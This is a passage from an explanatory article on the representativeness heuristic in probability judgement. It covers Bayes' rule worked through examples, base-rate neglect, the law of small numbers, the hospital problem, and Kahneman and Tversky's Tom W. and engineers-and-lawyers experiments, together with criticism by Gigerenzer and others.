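# The representativeness heuristic: judging probability by resemblance, and its use in the study of language

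## Probability, base rates and rules of thumb

The representativeness heuristic is the habit of judging how probable something is by how well it resembles or represents a category or process. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed it in 1972 to explain why people's probability estimates depart from probability theory. Researchers have argued ever since about which of those departures are mistakes and how many the heuristic explains.

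### Two probabilities that look alike

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the supposition that another is true. The usual notation is P(H | E), which reads "the probability of H given E", where H is a hypothesis and E is a piece of evidence. The definition is a fraction:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

P(H | E) is the share of cases with E in which H also holds. The reverse, P(E | H), has the same numerator but a different denominator, P(H) instead of P(E). Since H and E are seldom equally common, the two probabilities are seldom equal.

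The probability of A given B can differ greatly from the probability of B given A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates this with American deaths in the year 2000. About 2.4 million Americans died that year. About 16.6 million Americans were 75 or older, and 1.36 million of them died. The probability that an American died, given that he or she was at least 75, was therefore 1.36/16.6, or about 8%. The probability that an American was at least 75, given that he or she died, was 1.36/2.4, or about 57%.

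With less familiar material, people often confuse the probability of A given B with the probability of B given A. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* recounts that in 1955 the psychologists Meehl and Rosen noticed that their colleagues tended to treat the probability of a sign given a diagnosis as if it were the probability of the diagnosis given the sign.

### Bayes' rule, worked twice

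Suppose a library holds 900 novels, 20% of which are thin, and 100 books of poetry, 80% of which are thin. A visitor takes a book at random and finds that it is thin. What is the probability that it is poetry?

| | Thin | Thick | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Poetry | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Of the 260 thin books, 80 are poetry, so the probability that a thin book is poetry is 80/260, about 31%. Thinness is decent evidence of poetry, since a poetry book is four times as likely as a novel to be thin. The probability is still well below one half because only 10% of the library's books are poetry. That 10% is the base rate, which is how common a category is in the population before we know anything about the individual case.

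Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century cleric Thomas Bayes, reaches the same figure without a table. It follows in one step from the definition above, since P(H and E) is the same as P(H) × P(E | H):

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

Write the same line for the rival hypothesis, not-H, and divide the first line by the second. P(E) cancels, and what remains is the odds form of the rule:

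posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Prior odds are the odds before considering the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio, P(E | H) / P(E | not-H), is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. In the library example, the prior odds of poetry are 100/900, or 1/9, and the likelihood ratio is 80%/20%, or 4. Multiplying them gives posterior odds of 4/9, which is a probability of 4/(4 + 9), or 31% again.

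The odds form is worth the extra work because it keeps the base rate separate from the strength of the evidence. If the library instead had 500 novels and 500 poetry books, the prior odds would be 1, and the odds that the same thin book is poetry would be 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

Ignoring good evidence can even lead to more correct judgments. A librarian who calls every thin book poetry and every thick book a novel gets 800 of the original 1,000 books right, while one who calls every book a novel gets 900 right. According to Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021), in *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*, Meehl and Rosen likewise argued that a psychological test is worth using only if it yields more correct decisions than the base rates alone would.

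*The psychology of Bayesian reasoning* (Mandel, 2014) discusses a well-known problem about breast cancer screening. In the problem, 1% of the women have cancer, 80% of women with cancer test positive, and 9.6% of women without it also test positive. The prior odds are 1 to 99 and the likelihood ratio is a little over 8, so a woman who tests positive has a 7.8% probability of having cancer. Most of the physicians who tried the problem estimated 70 to 80%.

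A physician who left out the base rate but otherwise calculated correctly would answer 0.80/(0.80 + 0.096), or 89%. One who took P(E | H) for P(H | E) would answer 80%, which Mandel observes is a better fit to the physicians' figures. In the library problem both mistakes lead to 80%, so a wrong answer there would not show which one a person had made. To test for the second mistake, Villejoubert and Mandel (2002), in *The inverse fallacy*, asked 45 people for the probability of a hypothesis and the probability of its negation, given the same evidence. The two answers should add up to 100%, but they may not if a person reverses the conditional. In the screening problem, for example, the reversed figures are 80% and 9.6%, which fall about ten points short. The participants' answers departed from 100%, and from Bayes' rule, as would be expected if they had reversed the conditional.

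### Rules of thumb

A heuristic is a rule of thumb, a quick way to reach an answer that often works but is not guaranteed to. The term was in use well before 1972. The mathematician George Polya developed heuristic principles for problem-solving in 1945, and *Simon's scissors* links Polya to Allen Newell, who took Polya's courses at Stanford, and to Newell's collaborator Herbert Simon, who studied heuristics by building computer models of them.

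In *Judgment under uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) extended the idea to judgements of probability and explained it by analogy with eyesight. People judge how far away an object is partly by how sharply they see it. This rule has some validity, because in any one scene more distant objects look less sharp. But people overestimate distances on hazy days, when everything is blurred, and underestimate them on very clear days. The same rule produces both the good estimates and the bad ones, and because the errors are predictable, psychologists can infer the rule from their pattern.

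"Thin, so probably poetry" is a heuristic of this kind. It works well in the library with equal numbers of novels and poetry books, but badly in the one with nine novels to every book of poetry. On Tversky and Kahneman's account, judging by representativeness works the same way, except that the cue is resemblance rather than thinness.

Their article ended by calling such heuristics "highly economical and usually effective", but warned that they lead to systematic errors. In a 2005 review of the field for the *Handbook of Cognition*, Craig McKenzie repeats a complaint that the article gave many examples of the errors and none of the effectiveness. This was partly because researchers cannot tell whether people used a heuristic or probability theory when both give the same answer, so they looked for questions on which the two disagree. Their experiments were therefore bound to collect mistakes,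 and their error rate is a poor guide to the error rate in ordinary life.

### What counts as an error

Calling a judgement mistaken requires a standard to compare it with. Psychologists call this standard a norm or a normative model, an account of how a person ought to judge. Bayes' rule is the norm for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Kahneman and Tversky (1982), in *On the study of statistical intuitions*, held that one shows an error by comparing people's answers with an established fact or an accepted rule of arithmetic, logic or statistics. They added that an answer can contradict such a rule without being an error, because the person may have misunderstood the question or the experimenter may have misread the answer.

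They also distinguished people who do not accept a rule from people who accept it but fail to apply it. One of them used to ask squash players whether the better player should prefer a game to 9 points or a game to 15. Most said it made no difference. When they heard the argument that a fluke result is less likely in a long game, just as in a large sample, nearly all of them agreed at once that they had been wrong. These players knew the rule but had not realized that it applied to squash.

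The norm itself can be disputed. The library problem leaves no room for dispute because it supplies every number and stipulates that the visitor chose at random. Real cases are less clear. A woman with a positive mammogram belongs to the class of women her age, the class of women with her family history, and many others, each with its own rate of cancer. Mandel points out that if she has several known risk factors, the rate for all forty-year-olds is the wrong starting point for her, and that what a sensible reader believes before seeing the evidence may differ from the base rate printed in a question. Einhorn and Hogarth argued in 1981 that there is no generally accepted way to pick the right class.

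The philosopher L. J. Cohen went much further. Cohen argued that people accept a normative theory only if it agrees with their intuitions, so intuition is the final standard and experiments cannot show it to be irrational. This view has some historical support. Theorists gave up the rule that one should always maximise the expected sum of money after the St Petersburg paradox showed, in 1713, that it led to choices nobody found reasonable. Most psychologists were still unpersuaded by Cohen, as McKenzie reports, and Einhorn and Hogarth's more moderate criticism had more influence. That criticism means that each experiment needs its own check on whether the norm fits the question participants thought they were answering, though it does not clear people of error in general.

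### The intuitive statistician

During the 1960s most researchers in this area thought that the norms described people rather well. The phrase "intuitive statistician" came from Egon Brunswik, who applied it to the perceptual system, which has to estimate sizes and distances from unreliable cues. Ward Edwards and a group at the University of Michigan extended the idea to judgement in general. In 1967 Cameron Peterson and Lee Roy Beach published a review of 110 articles, covering more than 160 experiments in which people estimated quantities such as averages, variances, correlations and the probabilities of compound events.

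Their verdict was favourable. "Man gambles well", they wrote, in a passage quoted in *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977), and they thought that statistical theory gave "a good first approximation" to a psychological theory of inference. They claimed only that when people judged how variable a set of numbers was, for example, their answers came close to those of someone who worked out the squared deviations. Nobody supposed that people did this calculation in their heads.

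The standard experiment on Bayes' rule used two bags of poker chips, one with 70 red and 30 blue, the other with 70 blue and 30 red. A coin toss selected a bag, and the participant saw 12 chips drawn from it one at a time, each returned before the next draw. After every chip, the participant estimated the probability that it was the mainly red bag. At the end of the sequence, the experimenter revealed which bag it was and began a new sequence. In some studies, each participant made hundreds of estimates.

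The correct answers are easy to calculate in odds form. The coin sets the prior odds at 1. Each red chip multiplies the odds by 70/30, or 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by the same amount. One red chip should bring the estimate to 70%. After eight red and four blue, the odds are (7/3)⁴, nearly 30 to 1, or a probability of about 97%. Participants revised their estimates in the right direction but not far enough, which Edwards called conservatism. On this view, people were broadly Bayesian, and their changes of opinion were "very orderly" but "insufficient in amount".

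Tversky had met this research as a postdoctoral fellow in Edwards's laboratory, and later presented it at a seminar that Kahneman ran in Jerusalem. Kahneman did not believe it. "I knew I was a lousy intuitive statistician", he recalled (quoted by Lejarraga and Hertwig), and he saw no reason to think other people were any better. By 1972 the two were writing that "man is apparently not a conservative Bayesian: he is not Bayesian at all". They made the case to a wide audience in their 1974 *Science* article, where they proposed that people rely on a few heuristics instead of the calculations that probability theory requires. One of their main examples was base-rate neglect, the tendency to give the base rate too little weight or none. Opinion changed so fast that Slovic and colleagues imagined a psychological Rip van Winkle who falls asleep over Peterson and Beach's review and wakes a few years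 later to find the field transformed.

The two camps were partly describing different errors. Conservatism, as seen in the poker-chip task, is revising the prior odds too little in response to evidence, while base-rate neglect is starting from the wrong prior odds. When a coin toss picks the bag, the prior odds are 1, so ignoring the base rate does not affect a participant's answer. This version of the task could therefore hardly have exposed the base-rate neglect that Kahneman and Tversky later reported.

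Lejarraga and Hertwig attribute much of the reversal to a change in how psychologists ran their experiments. Edwards's participants learned by watching chips come out of a bag, whereas Kahneman and Tversky's mostly read a short description and gave a single answer, without practice or feedback. Of the 18 tasks behind the 1974 article, 16 relied on description alone, and in a sample of 604 experiments Lejarraga and Hertwig found that this format had dominated research ever since. This historical pattern cannot prove that the format caused the change in results, and they accept that other factors probably contributed. Random error may be one of them, because it pulls estimates towards the middle of the scale, which can look like conservatism or base-rate neglect depending on the numbers in the problem.

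Some more direct evidence supports them. In a 2007 experiment that Mandel describes, Williams and Mandel went back to letting people learn from cases. For each of 28 sets of 20 patients, participants saw the patients one at a time, noted who carried a virus and who had an illness, and then judged a conditional probability. They overestimated the low probabilities and underestimated the high ones, a form of the conservatism that Edwards had reported some forty years earlier.

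## What representativeness means

Kahneman and Tversky defined the heuristic in *Subjective probability* (1972, reprinted in 1982). Someone who uses it judges the probability of an event or a sample by the degree to which it is "similar in essential properties to its parent population" and "reflects the salient features of the process by which it is generated". The parent population is the larger group that the sample comes from, such as all the births in a city. In most of the early experiments, the process was random, such as tossing a coin.

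Their questions about birth order show the two parts separately. Participants imagined a survey of every family with six children in a city. In 72 of the families, the exact order of births was girl, boy, girl, boy, boy, girl (GBGBBG). Participants estimated how many families had the order BGBBBB. The best estimate is also 72, because if boys and girls are equally likely and no birth affects the next, every exact order of six has the same probability, 1 in 64. But 75 of the 92 participants gave a lower number, and the median estimate was 30. Five boys and one girl don't closely resemble a population that is half female.

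Participants also judged the order BBBGGG less likely than GBBGBG. Both orders have three boys and three girls, so proportions cannot explain the difference. But BBBGGG looks too orderly to be random, which means it fails the second part of the definition.

The first of these results has another possible explanation. Of the 64 possible orders, 20 contain three boys and only 6 contain five. Someone who overlooked the word "exact" and thought about families with five boys in any order would be right to expect fewer of them, about 22 (72 × 6/20). The second result is harder to explain this way.

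People judge coin tosses the same way. Tversky and Kahneman reported in their 1974 article that people think the sequence HTHTTH is more likely than HHHTTT, which does not look random, or HHHHTH, which does not look like the product of a fair coin. Each sequence has a probability of 1 in 64. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) explained that people judge a sequence most probable when it best represents both the long-run proportion of heads and the randomness of the tossing.

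The two parts of the definition can conflict. Suppose someone picks 100 people at random from a population that is half male. A sample of 50 men and 50 women matches the population exactly. But Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *Judgments Of and By Representativeness*, point out that 53 men and 47 women may seem more representative, because random samples are usually a little uneven. The even split is still more probable, at 8.0% compared with 6.7%.

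### The law of small numbers

These answers reflect an expectation about samples that Tversky and Kahneman had described a year before they named the heuristic. The law of large numbers is the theorem that the larger a random sample is, the more likely its proportions are to be close to those of the population. In *Belief in the law of small numbers* (1971), they argued that people expect small samples to match the population closely too. When people make up a series of coin tosses, for example, the share of heads in any short stretch stays closer to one half than it would with a real coin.

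The gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a run of one outcome the opposite outcome is due, follows from the same expectation. A gambler who has just seen four heads feels that tails is likely, because four heads and a tail would represent a fair coin better than five heads would. But the tosses are independent, so the probability of tails is still one half.

Tversky and Kahneman showed that people also commit the fallacy outside gambling. In their example, the average IQ of the eighth graders in a city is 100. A researcher picks 50 of them at random, and the first child tested has an IQ of 150. What average should the researcher expect for the whole sample? The best estimate for each of the other 49 children is still 100, so the answer is (150 + 49 × 100)/50, or 101. Many people say 100, which would be right only if the other children tended to have below-average IQs to make up for the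 first. In a larger sample the expected average would be closer to 100, but only because the first score would count for less.

Even people with training in statistics made mistakes of this kind. Tversky and Kahneman gave a questionnaire to psychologists at two professional meetings. One question described an experiment on 20 people that had confirmed the researcher's theory with a statistically significant result (z = 2.23, where z is the result's distance from no effect, in standard errors). The psychologists estimated the probability that a second group of 10 people would give a significant result by itself. Their median answer was 85%, and only 9 of the 84 respondents answered between 40% and 60%.

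A reasonable answer is about 48%. Suppose the true effect is the same size as the effect in the first group. The second group is half as large, so its z will average 2.23 divided by the square root of 2, or about 1.58. The one-tailed test specified in the question requires a z of 1.645 for significance. The average result falls just short of this, so the second group will reach significance a little less than half the time.

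Another question was about what a doctoral student should do after finding a surprising effect in 40 animals and repeating the study with 20 more. The second effect was in the same direction but too weak to be significant. The most popular advice, from 30 respondents, was to look for an explanation of the difference between the two groups. But chance could easily produce a difference of that size (t = 0.53), so the student would probably have been, in Tversky and Kahneman's phrase, "explaining noise".

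More recent experiments support the law of small numbers but also find the opposite error in large samples. In *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017) gave participants incentives to judge samples of coin flips correctly. Participants overestimated how often short sequences would be balanced between heads and tails, but underestimated how likely large samples were to be close to an even split. People may have much the same picture of a sample whatever its size, which would be too regular for ten flips and too irregular for a thousand.

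Tversky and Kahneman treated the law of small numbers and the representativeness heuristic as separate hypotheses. The first is a belief about samples, and the second is a way of judging probability. A gambler could believe that tails becomes more likely after a run of heads and still calculate carefully from that mistaken premise.

### The hospital problem

If people judge a sample by how well it resembles the population, its size should have little effect on their judgment. Kahneman and Tversky tested this by asking people about two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15. Roughly half of all babies are boys, but the percentage varies from day to day. For a year, each hospital recorded the days on which more than 60% of the babies were boys. The question was which hospital recorded more such days.

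Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974 that 53 of 95 students said the numbers would be about the same, while 21 chose the larger hospital and 21 chose the smaller.

The right answer is the smaller hospital, because percentages vary more in small samples. On a given day, the probability that more than 60% of the babies are boys is about 15% at the smaller hospital (at least 10 out of 15) and about 7% at the larger (at least 28 out of 45). Over a year, this would happen on about 55 days at the smaller hospital and 25 at the larger. Even the students who chose the smaller hospital may not have understood this, since just as many chose the larger one.

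A day with 60% boys is just as far from the expected 50% at one hospital as at the other, so it resembles the population equally well at both. Someone who judged by resemblance alone would say "about the same", as most of the students did.

In *Studies of representativeness*, Bar-Hillel (1982) distinguishes two kinds of error. People may give weight to something that affects representativeness but not probability, such as how jumbled a birth order looks. They may also give too little weight to something that affects probability but not representativeness, such as the number of births in the hospital problem.

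Errors of the second kind are weaker evidence for the heuristic. *Representativeness and fallacies of probability judgment* (1984) reviews the evidence and concludes that ignoring sample size and base rates is distinct from judging by representativeness. Someone could start from resemblance and then correct for sample size, or ignore sample size without thinking about resemblance at all. The heuristic predicts an answer of "about the same", but so would any other method that ignored the number of births. The review also found that people do not entirely disregard sample size and base rates, which affect how confident people are in a judgement even when they do not properly affect the judgement itself.

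For decades nobody repeated the 1972 experiments directly. A research team has now given nine of the problems to 623 people online, following a plan it registered in advance, and found the original result for eight of them. This suggests that the answers were mostly not peculiar to the students who took part in 1972. Repeating the same problems cannot show whether representativeness is the reason for the answers.

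### Four kinds of representativeness

Psychologists soon applied the idea well beyond random samples. In their 1981 paper, Tversky and Kahneman described representativeness as a relation between a model and an instance or event associated with it. The model might be a person, a fair coin or the world economy. They distinguished four kinds of this relation.

| Relation | Example | What the judgement mainly depends on |
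|---|---|---|
| Value and distribution | A representative income for a college professor | How common people think the value is |
| Instance and category | John Updike as a representative American writer | Similarity to other members of the category |
| Sample and population | The population of Illinois as representative of that of the United States | Similarity to the population as a whole |
| Effect and cause | A high fever as representative of pneumonia | How often the two go together, or whether people believe that one causes the other |

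A representative sample has to reflect the variation in its population, which a single instance does not have to do. A man of average height, weight, age and income represents the men of his country quite well. A hundred such men would represent them badly, because the real population includes tall men, poor men and old men. Even a single instance can be representative in two senses. People think of New York as the essence of an American city, but Cincinnati is more like most American cities.

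Representativeness is broader than similarity, because an effect can represent its cause without looking like it. A fever can represent pneumonia, for example, and a murder can represent a murderer. Representativeness also has a direction. People say that a sample represents a population or that an act is representative of a person, but not normally the other way round.

Representativeness also differs from availability, another heuristic in the 1974 article. A person who uses availability judges how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. To judge whether a couple who live in different cities will separate within a year, a person using availability would try to remember other long-distance couples who had separated quickly, while a person using representativeness would compare this couple with an idea of what a failing relationship is like. The two methods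 may well give the same answer.

Statisticians and linguists use the word "representative" in yet another way. For them, a representative sample allows sound conclusions about the population, and a representative corpus is a collection of texts that allows sound conclusions about a language or one of its varieties. Whether a sample meets this standard depends on how the researcher chose it and what it contains. Psychologists who work on the heuristic instead study how representative a sample seems to people. A properly drawn random sample can seem quite unrepresentative, as when six tosses of a fair coin all come up heads.

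### Judgements of and by representativeness

The title of the 1981 paper refers to a further distinction, between judgements of representativeness and judgements by representativeness. In the first, a person judges how well something fits a model, such as how much a man seems like a librarian. In the second, the person uses that impression to judge a probability, such as how likely the man is to be a librarian. The first judgement can be sound even when the second is badly mistaken.

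Tversky and Kahneman set three conditions for explaining a judgement of probability by representativeness. People must be able to judge how representative something is. They must not base this judgement on probability or frequency, since the explanation would then be circular. Representativeness must also follow different rules from probability, because otherwise we could not tell which one people had used. The first relation in the table can fail the second condition. If people call an income representative because they think it is common, its representativeness cannot explain why they think so.

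Tversky and Kahneman argued that people rely on representativeness, even though it leads to mistakes, because it comes easily to mind and is often a good guide. Probable events tend to be more representative than improbable ones. People also overestimate how close this connection is.

The connection between resemblance and probability is weakest when the evidence is unreliable or the event is very specific. A candidate who does brilliantly in an interview seems like someone who would succeed in a difficult job, but interviews are poor predictors, and success may still be unlikely. Adding detail to a description can make it a better likeness, but can never make it more probable. For example, if four cards are drawn from a shuffled pack, the king of hearts, ace of spades, nine of diamonds and four of clubs seem more representative of a random draw than four cards of one suit. But only one of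 the 270,725 possible hands consists of those four cards, while 2,860 hands consist of a single suit.

The early work suggested that people judged some probabilities by representativeness alone. By 1981 Tversky and Kahneman had adopted the more moderate claim that representativeness strongly influences such judgements but does not completely determine them. Evidence that people make some use of base rates or sample size does not refute this claim. However, the claim is harder to test than the earlier one because it does not specify how much people will use this information.

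### Answering an easier question

Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article described heuristics in several ways but never defined them. Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, proposed a definition based on what they called attribute substitution, which Kahneman also explained in a Nobel lecture later that year. A person sets out to assess one thing (the target attribute) but instead assesses a related thing that comes to mind more readily (the heuristic attribute), usually without noticing. In the representativeness heuristic, the target attribute is probability and the heuristic attribute is representativeness.

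Kahneman's lecture illustrated this with a picture of two horses in a scene with depth. People are asked how large the horses are on the page. The two images are the same size, but one horse seems further away and therefore bigger, and people report that it is bigger. They understand what "size on the page" means, but they see the size of a horse in a three-dimensional scene and give that as their answer.

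Kahneman used the same reasoning against the suggestion that people give odd answers about probability because they interpret the question differently. He thought it very unlikely that educated people take "probable" to mean exactly the same as "similar". In his view, they know what the question was but don't notice that they have answered a different one. He allowed that there are exceptions. In one study, participants judged how likely the home team was to win each of 20 basketball games, and later rated how strong the teams were. The judged probabilities had a correlation of 0.99 with the teams' relative strengths. Participants could quite reasonably have taken a question about the likely winner as a question about which team is better. A high correlation between the answers to two questions therefore doesn't show by itself that people have confused the questions.

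Whether people substitute an easier question for a harder one can depend on what they have just been thinking about. Fritz Strack and colleagues asked students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The answers were almost uncorrelated when the happiness question came first, but the correlation was 0.66 when the dating question came first. Kahneman's interpretation is that the dating question evoked a feeling about that part of life, which the students then used to answer the harder question about happiness.

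Attribute substitution can also explain why people neglect sample size. When people think about a group, they tend to picture a prototype, a typical member with average characteristics. According to Kahneman in *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2003), people often judge a whole group by its prototype, which contains no information about the group's size. In one survey, respondents said how much their households would pay to save migratory birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. They seem to have priced their feelings about the image of one bird in oil. Likewise, in the hospital problem, "more than 60% boys" brings to mind the same image whether there are 15 babies or 45.

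People can notice a substitution and correct for it. They do so less often when they are rushed or busy with another task, and more often when they have studied statistics or when the question draws attention to what they have left out. Kahneman concluded that even then they usually correct too little, so their final answer stays close to their first impression.

### The charge of vagueness

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thought that representativeness did not explain anything. In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996), he objected to judging single events by the rules of probability. He also argued that the heuristics were still little more than labels after 25 years of research, and that nobody had specified when people would use representativeness or what mental steps it involved.

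This made it too easy to explain results after the fact. If participants give too little weight to base rates, a researcher can say that they judged by representativeness. If they give too much, the researcher can say that they used anchoring, another heuristic in the 1974 article, in which people start from an initial figure and adjust it too little. Gigerenzer compared the heuristics to Rorschach inkblots, in which people see whatever they like. He argued that a theory too vague to be wrong cannot be improved, and so may do more harm to a science than a wrong one.

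Kahneman and Tversky replied that representativeness "can be assessed experimentally" and so needs no definition in advance. A researcher asks one group how representative each of several outcomes is, and another group how probable the same outcomes are. If people judge probability by representativeness, the first set of answers should predict the second. In one such test, which used a sketch of a student called Tom W., the correlation between the two groups' average rankings was 0.97.

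This answers the charge that the heuristic is untestable, at least in cases like that one. The sketch suited the less popular subjects, so the two groups' rankings should have disagreed if the second group had relied on base rates. The first group's rankings correlated negatively with the estimated base rates (−0.65), so that group was not simply reporting how common each subject was.

Kahneman and Tversky's reply is a weaker answer to the demand for an account of when people use the heuristic and how it works. They thought the demand unreasonable, and said that much good psychology would fail to meet it. Their example was the Gestalt principles of perception, such as the rule that people see similar shapes as belonging together. These principles are useful even though they don't predict how people will group the shapes in every picture.

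Attribute substitution, proposed six years later, supplied some of what Gigerenzer had asked for by describing a process and identifying conditions that make an error more likely. But it also allowed more explanations, since Kahneman accepted that there is no finite list of attributes people might substitute. A researcher who asks about the couple in different cities still cannot reliably predict whether people will think of other couples who broke up or compare this one with a stereotype.

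## Prediction by resemblance and the neglect of base rates

The hospital problem and the birth orders are about samples, but many everyday predictions are about one person, for whom we have some evidence, such as an interview or a test score. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) proposed that people also make these predictions by representativeness, choosing the outcome that best fits the evidence.

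The weaker the evidence, the closer a prediction should stay to the base rate. But someone who predicted purely by representativeness would ignore both the base rate and the accuracy of the evidence, because neither affects how well an outcome fits the evidence. They would ignore the number of births in the hospital problem for the same reason.

### Tom W.

Their best-known study uses a sketch of Tom W., a student who is highly intelligent but not very creative. He likes tidy systems and writes dull, mechanical prose with an occasional corny pun or flash of science fiction. He has little sympathy for other people and does not enjoy their company, but he has a deep moral sense.

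Sixty-five people ranked nine fields of graduate study by how similar Tom was to the typical student in each. Another 114 people, all graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying each one now. They were also told that a psychologist had written the sketch during Tom's last year of high school, using projective tests, in which a person responds to ambiguous material such as inkblots. A third group of 69 people saw no sketch and guessed what percentage of first-year graduate students were in each field.

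| Field | Estimated share of students | Average rank for similarity | Average rank for likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 7% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Engineering | 9% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Business administration | 15% | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Physical and life sciences | 12% | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Library science | 3% | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Law | 9% | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Medicine | 8% | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Humanities and education | 20% | 7.2 | 7.6 |
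| Social science and social work | 17% | 8.2 | 8.0 |

The two sets of ranks are almost the same, with a correlation of 0.97. Judged likelihood had a correlation of −0.65 with the estimated base rates. Tom happened to resemble students in the smaller fields, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that people used the base rates backwards.

More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to be in computer science than in humanities or education. The estimated base rates are 20% for humanities and education and 7% for computer science, so the prior odds are nearly 3 to 1 in favour of humanities and education. The students were right only if the likelihood ratio is at least that large, meaning that the sketch fits computer science students about three times as often as it fits students of humanities and education.

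Kahneman and Tversky thought the larger field probably contained more people like Tom, but they did not measure this. If the description is accurate, a ratio of three is not absurd, because the description is so close to the popular image of a programmer. The ranking by itself is therefore not a clear error.

Their better argument relies on what the psychology students believed. After making their predictions, the students estimated how often someone could pick the right field from various kinds of information. Their median estimate was 23% for projective tests, compared with 53% for what high school students say about their own interests and plans. Someone who always answered "humanities and education" would be right 20% of the time, according to the estimated base rates. So the students thought projective tests were hardly better than the base rates alone, yet they ranked the fields as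 if the sketch easily outweighed the base rates. They could have argued that Tom's sketch was more revealing than most, although it came from the same kind of test.

An earlier version of the paper, *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1972), includes a follow-up question that the journal article left out. The students read that Tom was in fact training to teach handicapped children, and had to outline a theory relating his personality to this choice. Only 24% mentioned that the sketch might be inaccurate, though doubting it would have been the sensible response. Most pointed to Tom's competence or deep moral sense, or suggested that he needed to deal with people he considered inferior. The question may have encouraged this, since asking them to connect his personality to his career implied that they knew his personality.

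### Warning people that the evidence is weak

People who take account of accuracy should rely less on a sketch when they know that such sketches are a poor guide. Kahneman and Tversky tested this with five short descriptions of ninth-grade boys, supposedly written by a counsellor after an interview. The boys were now first-year graduate students, and participants ranked the same nine fields for each. The researchers told 55 participants that students like themselves got about 55% of these predictions right, and told another 50 that the figure was about 27%.

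The lower figure, 27%, made people less confident. On average, they put the probability that their first choice was right at 56%, compared with 70% in the other group. Even so, they were about twice as confident as the lower figure justified.

But the participants who expected poor accuracy did not rank the fields any closer to the base rates. The average correlation between a participant's rankings and the base rates was 0.16 in that group and 0.13 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rankings are a coarse measure, because someone can revise a probability without changing the order of the fields. However, an accuracy of 27% is not much better than the 20% a person could get by always naming the largest field. With evidence that weak, at least some of the more popular fields should have moved up.

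For all five boys, the likelihood rankings closely followed the similarity rankings made by a separate group, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.96. The correlations between the likelihood rankings and the base rates ranged from −0.35, for a boy most people expected to study computer science, to 0.62, for one they expected to study business administration. Whether a prediction agreed with the base rates therefore depended on whether the boy resembled students in a popular field.

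The participants then ranked the fields for another student, Don, about whom they knew only that he had taken part in the original study and was now a first-year graduate student. This time the correlation with the base rates was 0.74. People evidently had some idea of how many students were in each field, but used it only when they had no description.

### Engineers and lawyers

In the Tom W. study, participants had to supply the base rates themselves, and nobody knew the correct answer. Kahneman and Tversky avoided both problems in their next experiment. Participants read that psychologists had interviewed and tested 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and written a short description of each. They were told they would see five of the 100 descriptions, picked at random, and judge the probability that each described an engineer. They would earn a bonus for coming close to an expert panel's answers.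 A second group received the same instructions and descriptions, but with 70 engineers and 30 lawyers.

One description was of Jack, a careful, conservative man of 45 who has no interest in politics and spends his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. The question repeated the base rate by asking for the probability that Jack was "one of the 30 engineers in the sample of 100", so forgetting the number cannot explain why people failed to use it.

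Nobody knows exactly how much more often such a description would fit an engineer than a lawyer. The experiment doesn't require this information, because it compares two groups that read the same description. Call the likelihood ratio of the description R. By the odds form of Bayes' rule, the odds that Jack is an engineer are:

with 70 engineers: (70/30) × R

with 30 engineers: (30/70) × R

Dividing the first line by the second cancels R and leaves (70/30)/(30/70), which is 49/9, or 5.44. The odds in the group with 70 engineers should therefore be 5.44 times the odds in the group with 30, whatever the description. This assumes only that the two groups interpret the description the same way, which is reasonable if they are similar people.

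How much the probability should change depends on the starting point. Suppose people in the group with 30 engineers give a description a 50% chance of belonging to an engineer. Those are odds of 1, so the odds in the other group should be 5.44, and the probability should be 5.44/6.44, or about 84%. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

| Answer with 30 engineers | Answer that Bayes' rule requires with 70 engineers |
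|---|---|
| 10% | 38% |
| 30% | 70% |
| 50% | 84% |
| 70% | 93% |
| 90% | 98% |

The average answer over the five descriptions was 50% in the group with 30 engineers and 55% in the group with 70, a rise of only 5 points. An average over several descriptions should rise by less than the 34 points in the middle row, because answers near 0% or 100% should change less. But if the five descriptions had produced the five answers in the left-hand column, for example, the average should still have risen by about 27 points, from 50% to about 77%.

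It was not zero, however. With 85 people in one group and 86 in the other, a difference of five points was statistically significant (p < 0.01). Kahneman and Tversky wrote both that people "largely ignored" the base rates and that the base rates had a "minimal effect", and the second phrase is the more accurate. A way to measure the effect is to give the prior odds an adjustable weight, w:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^w × likelihood ratio

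The weight is 1 for someone who follows Bayes' rule and 0 for someone who ignores the base rate. For a single description, an increase from 50% to 55% multiplies the odds by 1.22, instead of the 5.44 that Bayes' rule requires, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.12. This is only a rough guide, because the 50% and 55% are averages over different descriptions.

An average also cannot show whether everyone gave the base rate a little weight or a few people gave it a lot. If the descriptions were like those in the table, an increase of five points could come from about a fifth of the participants following Bayes' rule and the rest ignoring the base rate. "People neglect base rates" could therefore describe a habit that everyone has to some degree or one that only most people have.

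### Worthless evidence and no evidence

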